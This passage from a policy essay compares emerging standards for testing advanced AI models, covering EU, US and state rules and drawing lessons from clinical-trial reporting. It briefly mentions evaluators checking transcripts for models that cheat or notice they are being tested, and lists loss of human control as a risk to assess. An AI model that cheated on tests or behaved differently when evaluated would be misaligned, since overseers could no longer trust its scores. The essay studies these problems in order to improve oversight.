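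Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, described where the other drafts stood in July 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved; cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
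| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; comments under review |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

In October 2026, all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October. CEN and CENELEC then had ten weeks left to meet their own target.

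Much of the AI Act already applies. Its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities also began enforcement. A further ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The main exception is the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, a developer of CV-sorting software has one harmonised standard to follow but does not have to meet any high-risk duties for another year.

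The EU is also looking at how standards are made. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how the AI standards are made, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

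### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards would help the company with the virus questions. They cover high-risk systems, which the law mostly identifies by their use, such as hiring or running a power grid. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has thousands of uses, and the AI Act covers such models in a separate chapter that was not in the Commission's original proposal. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for that chapter. It points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

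The AI Act called for the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. Work began on 30 September 2024. The experts circulated three drafts, in November, December and March, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Drafting took a little over nine months. The Code was ten weeks late but came out three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

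The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most advanced models, those that pose systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Their evaluations must be at least state of the art, and other evaluators must be able to reproduce them. The evaluations must also have internal validity, so that a score reflects the model rather than a fault in the test, and external validity, so that the result holds outside the test.

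The evaluators have to make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, because a careless test could miss a dangerous ability. Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer then reports its evidence to the AI Office.

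Under these rules the company could not stop at its 100 multiple-choice questions if other developers had moved on to laboratory trials. But the Code doesn't specify the number of questions or the pass mark. The company defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies the decision to the AI Office. Of the four things an evaluation standard could settle, the Code goes furthest on reporting and access for outsiders. It sets general conditions for the protocol and leaves the pass mark largely to the developer.

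The drafters made evaluation a duty and left the methods to the people who run the tests, which is probably a large part of why they could finish in nine months. JTC 21, by contrast, has to write specifications detailed enough for an inspector to check. The phrase "state of the art" lets the duty become stricter as methods improve, without a new text. But it gives developers less certainty, because they and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is.

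Even the simpler parts of the Code have needed explaining. One commitment requires developers to say who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* analysed how to interpret that commitment and added a detailed checklist. The report draws on the long experience that companies in other safety-critical industries have of dividing up responsibility for risk. Anyone writing a similar checklist for state-of-the-art virus tests would have much less experience to draw on.

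The Code is voluntary. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to show the AI Office that they comply with the law, but not the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules.

### The American framework

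The US government has also designed a standard from above, much faster and mostly out of public view. In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which told national security officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process is meant to work. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access to the model before it goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

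On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, at most nine weeks after the order. It did not release the document or the measurements, or say when companies would start using the framework, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

Comparing the American officials' nine weeks with Europe's three years and five months is unfair to JTC 21, which has to cover ten subjects and satisfy 34 national bodies. The officials had one main subject and needed nobody else's agreement. Secrecy also helps with this kind of test, because a published set of hacking tasks could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models on it, after which a high score would mean very little.

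The drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes in the classified process. The Federation's main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch an error. If the classified tasks measured the wrong skill, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and the public would never learn why. By contrast, an engineer who spots a flaw in an internet standard can object on a mailing list, and a European consumer group can at least comment on a draft. The framework also does little for people who are left out when companies design their own tests. A hospital whose computers might be attacked, for example, has no say in the classified process either.

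The Federation would bring in government-funded research centres that don't depend on AI developers for money, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their staff already have secure facilities and could assess models without publishing the tests. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined. An extra assessor would take more time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department.

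## The case for practice first and legal duties later

The UK did not sign the September call for mandatory testing. On the same day, its Prime Minister made a looser commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI says it will contribute by working with developers to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

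AISI's plan covers the first half of the staged route, in which evaluators learn by testing and public institutes write down the agreed practices. In the second half, a law makes those practices mandatory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law on advanced AI, argues for this second half. Mueller and Yoo would mostly stop at the voluntary standard. The countries that signed the September call would impose legal duties first.

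AISI has tested advanced models for three years, and its statements suggest that this experience goes out of date quickly. In March 2025 its director said that nobody should expect mature standards for the AI then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). By October 2026 AISI thought that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were emerging earlier, while a model was still in development. A 2025 law requiring one particular test just before release would have missed those earlier risks. But voluntary practice has fallen behind too, which is an argument against waiting for it.

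### Writing the practice down

NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary draft guide that NIST published on 30 January 2026, covers tests graded by software, such as the 100 virus questions. It draws on what CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, learned from evaluating advanced models with leading American AI organisations.

A company that did follow it would first write down which ability it wants to measure and how it will use the result. It would then record whether its questions measure that ability directly or only stand in for it, as the virus questions stand in for laboratory skill. It would also check whether the questions could have leaked into the model's training data.

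Next, the company would design the test protocol. NIST wants evaluators to consider whether scores will be comparable between models, whether the test resembles real use, what it will cost, and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. Kristen Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that internet access is a particularly important choice because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The staff would then write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs.

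The last part is analysis and reporting. The company would calculate how uncertain its score is and share the details of the test, ideally including the result for each question and transcripts of the model's answers. It would also claim only what the test supports, so it could report that the model scored 66% on these questions under these settings, but not that the model is safe.

The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. Other institutes were still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December.

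Some of the comments identify gaps in the draft. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 advanced models. The researchers found that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, often gets different results when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An average score doesn't show this variation. A model that scores 66% on a 100-question test might fail the same 34 questions every time, in which case the company knows the model's weaknesses, or it might fail a different 34 on each run. NIST treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, but the Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task, would make them a basic requirement.

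The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race, then compared its experience with NIST's draft. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, argues that evaluators make their most important decision at the start, when they choose what to measure. Even a well-run test can miss discrimination completely if they don't choose to look for it. The signatories also asked NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when a test finds harm. The lack of such advice matters for the virus test too, because a company could follow every step of the draft, get an alarming score and launch anyway.

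Ten governments have been doing similar work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a preliminary list of agreed practices in February (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). They completed a full guide, *Best Practice*, around the time of their July meeting in Seoul (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It builds on NIST's draft and covers the steps in much the same order.

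The network contributes most on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. If an evaluator tries 20 wordings and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups that don't overlap. Evaluators use two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report, and don't look at those questions until the tuning is finished. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb.

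Evaluators should also grade every model the same way, though they may prompt each one differently to find out the most it can do. The network tells them to check a sample of the automatic grades against human grades and to record whether the model's safeguards were on. They should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested.

The guide doesn't cover how to write a test or interpret its result, so it wouldn't help the company write its 100 questions or decide what 66% means. It also leaves out red teaming, expert assessments, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the special problems of testing agents. The network's members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

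In August 2026 NIST published a draft that takes a quite different approach, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation uses a four-stage method to build an assessment around its own goals, rather than relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". The assessment consists of events, like a decathlon. The events and a set of tools produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A hospital might combine medical questions with a trial in which nurses use the system on a ward. But another hospital might build an assessment so different that nobody could compare the two hospitals' results.

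| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests, from the choice of aim to the published claim | Other kinds of test; what to do about a bad result | Draft; comments closed in March |
| The network's guide | Running existing automated tests, especially capability elicitation | Writing tests, interpreting results, red teaming, uplift studies, the special problems of agents | Finished in July; voluntary |
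| TEVV-Athlon | Building a custom assessment of a system's real-world effects | A common test that would let outsiders compare systems | Draft; comments closed in October |

NIST has started on one of the missing subjects, measuring uplift. On 24 November its AI centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, requested comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is also trying to move from guidance to a formal standard. In 2025 it released an outline of the general testing standard that it plans to submit to the ordinary standards process, and it intends the text to fit with ISO and IEC standards on AI testing.

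### Laws that require a practice without fixing a test

Developers' safety policies have already followed most of the staged route. In September 2023 several companies began voluntarily publishing policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they would use, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR then set out what the policies that 12 companies had published by that time had in common.

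California has since made this practice a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define dangerous levels of ability, test their models against them and use outside evaluators. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

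Under SB 53, the company with the virus test could choose its own questions and pass mark, but once its framework promised the test before every release, skipping it would break the law. Developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If NIST finished its guide to benchmark tests and most developers adopted it, the company would probably have to address it in its framework, without any change to the law.

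New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Unlike SB 53 and most of the other frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

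Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for later laws. Companies know most about their own systems, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies check the companies' claims.

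Written practice becomes useful to the law when officials have to check a company's claims. An official can do little with a one-sentence assurance, but if the company reports a test in full, the official can ask a specialist whether the test supports its conclusion. With a guide like NIST's, both sides know in advance which details to expect.

The Carnegie paper argues that SB 53 is not enough. It says California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster than regulators are used to. The paper adds that early decisions about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be will affect how California manages risk for years. The staged route therefore still carries some risk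 of early mistakes, though part of that risk moves from the choice of a test to the design of the reporting system.

### Will the law ever require more than companies already do?

A sceptic would point out that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow the kind of policies that the leading developers already had. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI adds that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard prevented this.

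If the company's model scored 66% and the company decided that the 60% limit was too strict, it could raise the limit in its framework to 70% and launch. Under SB 53 it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. Journalists and officials would then know about the change, which is better than a quiet change of policy, but the model would be on sale.

Stronger duties may also never arrive. AISI isn't asking for any, and the White House's testing framework is voluntary. Developers may set up a substitute before legislators act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

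Defenders of the staged route can reply that three states already have AI safety laws, and that these laws have become stricter over time. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed SB 53. Even a law that only copies current practice can bind companies that haven't adopted it. METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety policy had done so. A law that demanded adequate practices, as ARI wants, would need a trusted test of danger, which nobody has yet.

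This reply works better for test methods than for pass marks. With more practice, the company should learn whether its questions predict laboratory success and how many it needs. But testing can't show how much risk is acceptable, so there is less reason to wait for practice to settle before setting the pass mark. Supporters of the staged route also haven't agreed on what should trigger the move from voluntary guidance to a legal duty. Illinois has at least set a date for its audits, although most of the guides auditors might use are still drafts.

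### How far one practice has got

Few evaluation practices are as uncontroversial as reporting the uncertainty of a score. Statisticians do it routinely, but some AI evaluators publish only a percentage. Others include a range, as Hong and colleagues did for their estimate of how much AI helped novices in the laboratory.

In January 2026 this practice appeared in a government draft. NIST asks evaluators to report a confidence interval or a standard error with each score, and it distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the test mainly reduces the first kind of uncertainty. Suppose the model always gets 50 of the virus questions right, always gets 18 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 32. Its expected score is 66%. The margin of error is about 9 points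 for a single run and about 8 points for the average of five runs, because the company has still asked only 100 different questions.

In February NIST followed with AI 800-3, a report on more advanced statistical methods. These use generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST applied them to 22 advanced language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases the methods measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

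In July, the practice appeared in the international network's guide, where one sentence in the part on debugging advises evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). This conflicts somewhat with the network's advice on splitting up the questions. If the company uses 75 of its 100 questions for tuning, it has 25 left for the final score, and the margin of error on a score of 66% grows to about 19 points. To have 100 questions left after the same split, it would have to write 400 in total.

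By December 2026, the practice of reporting a margin of error with every score had got only as far as a government draft and a finished but voluntary guide. The general testing standard that NIST is preparing may not include it, because NIST planned to leave out specific methods. A company could promise in its SB 53 framework to follow the practice, and it would then have to keep the promise.

From 2028, the Illinois audits could take the practice further. An auditor might check that every published score comes with a margin of error and an explanation of how the company calculated it, which would be easy to verify and to meet. A stricter auditor might also ask whether the company considered the margin when it decided to launch. If its next model scored 55% on the 100 questions, the score would be below the 60% line, but the plausible range would be about 45% to 65%. A rule that the whole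 range must be below the line would require a score of 50% or less. An auditor who checked only that the company had published the margin would not object to a launch at 55%.

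## Are standards followed without enforcement? The record of clinical trials

The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and most guides to AI evaluation are voluntary, so there is little direct evidence on whether developers will follow a standard that nobody enforces. Medicine has a longer record. Researchers and editors wrote a voluntary checklist for reporting clinical trials in 1996, journals later made trial registration a condition of publication, and the US Congress passed a law on reporting results. Other researchers have since checked thousands of trials against these rules.

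### From two proposals to one checklist

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment and which get a placebo or the usual care. Readers can't judge the result unless they know how the researchers assigned patients, and in the early 1990s published reports often left this out. In 1994 two groups, Standardised Reporting of Trials (SORT) and the Asilomar group, proposed remedies. Their work led in 1996 to a single checklist, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT). Revisions followed in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision and contains the current 30-item checklist.

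CONSORT is only partly a bottom-up standard. People who ran, analysed and published trials wrote it, but they wanted to change what most of their colleagues did rather than record it. It covers only how a trial is reported, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the list to measure a trial's quality.

A checklist for published reports doesn't help when trial results are never published. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results, which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. A 1997 US law had already created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious diseases, but not all complied.

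In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require that researchers who wanted to publish a trial in its member journals register it in advance, putting on public record what they planned to measure. Congress went further with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, under which a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, often has to post the results on the registry within a year of the last patient's final check-up for the main outcome. Officials needed almost a decade to write a rule clarifying which trials the law covered, and the rule took effect in 2017.

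This sequence resembles the staged route, except that Congress did not make the checklist mandatory. The law requires a table of results on a registry, whether or not the researchers ever write a report that follows CONSORT.

### How an item gets onto the checklist

For the 2025 version, Hopewell and colleagues first reviewed published criticism of the 2010 checklist, research on how reporting relates to bias, and suggestions from people who had written related guidelines. They turned this material into a list of possible changes and ran a Delphi survey on it. In this kind of survey, experts rate proposals separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so they can change their minds without having to argue with a senior colleague in person.

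The first round had 317 participants, who rated each item on a five-point scale and could add comments. By the third round, 290 remained. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results over two days in March 2023. The organisers ran anonymous polls when the experts disagreed, but these were advisory, and no fixed level of support guaranteed that an item would be included. A smaller executive group settled the wording the following month and sent it back to the 30 experts to check.

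The process added seven items, including ones on the authors' conflicts of interest, how the researchers looked for harm, and whether patients helped to design the trial. However, only 17 of the 317 participants in the process were patient representatives, while 198 were specialists in research methods.

A Delphi survey gives every rating the same weight, whereas the chair of an IETF working group is supposed to ask each objector for a technical reason. A lone expert with a good argument may still persuade others through the comments and the meeting. Agreement among experts doesn't prove that an item prevents errors. A companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, therefore gives the scientific background for each item, with published examples of good reporting.

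CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which makes it hard to hide dropouts. The diagram must show how many people were assigned to each group, how many received the treatment and how many were included in the final analysis, with the reasons for any losses.

Suppose researchers give 100 people a drug and another 100 a placebo. Thirty people stop taking the drug because it makes them sick, five leave the placebo group, and the researchers analyse only those who remain. In the drug group 49 of 70 recover (70%), against 57 of 95 on the placebo (60%), so the drug looks better. But if none of the people who left recovered, then 49% of the 100 people given the drug recovered, against 57% of the 100 given the placebo, and the placebo looks better. The diagram would show the 30 patients missing from the drug group and why they left.

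The company with the 100 virus questions could mislead readers in the same way, perhaps without intending to. Its model got 66 right. If the staff later drop 16 questions as badly worded, and the model had answered all 16 correctly, its score falls to 50 out of 84, or 59.5%, just under the 60% line. A diagram showing 100 questions asked, 84 scored and 16 dropped would prompt readers to ask how the staff chose the 16.

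### What journals' endorsement achieved

A journal can endorse CONSORT just by recommending it in the instructions to authors. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a review of 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The evaluations mainly compared trials in journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT, on 27 measures of how complete the reports were.

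Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at a strict 1% threshold. The largest gap was in allocation concealment, the steps that stop a doctor from knowing which group the next patient will join. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately, with a range from 1.25 to 2.61. If 30 of every 100 trials in other journals did so, about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals would. Trials in endorsing journals were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers chose the sample size. The two groups of journals did not differ in how precisely their trials described the treatment itself.

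None of the evaluations was an experiment, so stricter editors or more careful authors at the endorsing journals could explain the gap. Turner and colleagues also compared journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, but reporting may have been improving everywhere over the same years. Three of the five reviewers led the CONSORT group, but the reviewers acknowledged that reporting was still inadequate, that many of the evaluations had low or unclear validity, and that journals had not made clear to authors what endorsement required of them.

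To show that a checklist causes better reporting, researchers have to assign it at random. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a trial that did this. The researchers recruited journals that recommended CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. Authors who were revising a paper registered with an online tool, and a computer randomly gave some of them a checklist tailored to their kind of trial. The others got only help with drawing the flow diagram. The authors, the editors and the people who graded the papers did not know who was in which group. This design lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the tailored checklist, unless it arose by chance. They can't measure the effect of endorsement this way, because all the journals had already endorsed CONSORT.

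The studies in Turner's review also measured only whether a report contained the right information. A report can look complete even if the researchers changed their plan without saying so. They might set out to measure heart attacks, find no effect, and present the trial as a success because patients had less chest pain. CONSORT allows a change of outcome if the researchers declare and explain it.

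Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015 for undeclared changes to outcomes. They compared each published report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. Whenever a report broke CONSORT's rules on outcomes, the team sent the journal a letter of correction.

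| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on main outcomes, yet 20 of its 22 trials needed a letter, largely because authors had left out secondary outcomes or added new ones. Across all the journals, authors added 365 outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted.

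The editors' replies suggest that some of them did not fully understand the standard they had endorsed. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and those at *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results stayed the same. Goldacre and colleagues also made a few mistakes, including two they know of among the 756 discrepancies they reported.

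Their audit had no comparison group, so it doesn't contradict Turner's review. Reporting may be worse in journals that never endorsed CONSORT. But the audit does show that readers can't assume a particular trial complied just because the journal endorsed CONSORT.

### What journals achieved as gatekeepers

Journals can enforce a standard because researchers want to publish in them, and they did so with the 2005 registration rule. An editor can quickly check whether a trial has a registration number, whereas the COMPare team needed between one and seven hours to compare a single trial with its plan. This probably helps explain why editors insisted on registration but published trials with switched outcomes.

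Compliance is incomplete even for registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials from seven universities, all with main completion dates between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the editors' rule. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance. The rule does not constrain researchers who publish in less demanding journals or do not publish at all.

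Registration may also have changed what trials find. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

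In 12 of the later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials.

But ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that tougher comparisons explain the drop, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo, but they say they can't show that registration caused it.

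Their list of trials gives another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress created the registry, so their researchers could not have registered them at the outset. Many also appeared before 2005, so the editors' rule can't explain the change. The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

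For the virus test, the equivalent of registration would be a public, dated record of the number of questions, the grading method and the 60% threshold, posted before anyone tested the model. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers say whether they set the threshold in advance, but readers cannot check this without a dated record. The safety frameworks that state laws now require developers to publish could be part of such a record if they specified the threshold precisely enough.

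### What the legal duty achieved

Under the 2017 rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* that compliance was poor and not improving. They thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law.

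DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry repeatedly and worked out which trials were due to report results. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%. The share reported on time had been flat since July 2018. Drug and device companies had about three times the odds of meeting the deadline that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The US government's trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The study measured only whether results were on the registry, not their quality.

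It is harder to say how much reporting the law caused. An earlier study found that sponsors posted results for 13.4% of trials within a year and 38.3% eventually, but it included trials that the law did not cover, so the apparent improvement may come partly from a change in which trials were counted.

*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020 the universities had posted results on the same registry for 10.4% of their due trials. They had almost no legal duty to post, since the American law applied to only four of the due trials. The American figure was 63.8%, which suggests that even a law nobody enforces has some effect. But the American figure includes companies, which report more reliably than universities, and the British researchers may have published their results elsewhere.

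Researchers could better test whether the law increased reporting by comparing trials it covers with similar trials just outside it. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the more than 500,000 studies on the registry fall outside the law. If reporting rose after 2017 among the covered trials but stayed the same among the similar ones, the law would be the most likely cause. Lane recommends the same kind of comparison for AI standards. It would give stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but weaker evidence than an experiment.

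Officials have since become more active. Federal auditors concluded in 2022 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied. The NIH has since sent over 300 letters to institutions about possible breaches. The FDA now publishes its notices to sponsors, and inflation has raised the fine to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

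It isn't clear whether this has worked. The California study was published in December 2025, but it covers trials that reached their main completion date by 2017, before the crackdown. Researchers had posted results on the registry for 46% of them. They had published results somewhere for 81% within five years, so the registry figure understates how much reached the public. The law also didn't cover some of the trials.

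### Checklists for AI evaluation

STREAM is the closest thing AI evaluation has to CONSORT. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, far fewer people than CONSORT surveyed. They sorted the 28 criteria into six categories and wrote examples of excellent reports. They call the standard a starting point and expect to revise it as the science of evaluation matures.

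*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports available, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they provide a baseline for later reports.

If those companies' later reports satisfy more of the criteria, STREAM may be part of the reason, but the evidence would have the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of CONSORT. There are also too few leading developers for a convincing statistical comparison. Academic papers that evaluate AI models are far more numerous, so journals or conferences could give a checklist to randomly chosen authors, as WebCONSORT did, and see whether their papers became more complete. A positive result would still be weak evidence about companies, whose reports can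 affect their sales.

Medicine already has checklists for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI tools and STARD-AI for studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that none of these guidelines fits a test of what a general-purpose model can do off the shelf, which is the kind of test our company runs. It describes a separate checklist for such tests, VERSIO-AI, which other guidelines would ideally absorb. ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, also sets out principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* and hopes they will apply to developers, governments and independent researchers.

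AI evaluators therefore have several overlapping proposals, much as trial researchers did in 1994. An attempt to find common ground is following the same sequence of steps as CONSORT. A systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected the practices that evaluators consider useful, with two reviewers at each step to limit bias. *Evaluation Cards* notes that the review may under-represent newer or less prominent views. By June 2026, the review's findings were the starting point for a Delphi survey on consensus standards for evaluation.

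Such a survey can establish what experts regard as the minimum. Experts had already agreed on CONSORT, and hundreds of journals had endorsed it, when the COMPare team found breaches in 58 of 67 trials.

### Who could send back an incomplete report?

Nobody in AI quite does the job of a journal editor. A company can publish its own model report without anyone else's acceptance. If the report on the virus test omits the number of questions, no editor holds it back until the company adds it.

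The EU's AI Office comes closest, because developers send it evidence under the Code of Practice and the Commission can fine them. But this makes it more like the FDA than a journal, and the FDA's power to fine did not produce good compliance while the agency did not use it.

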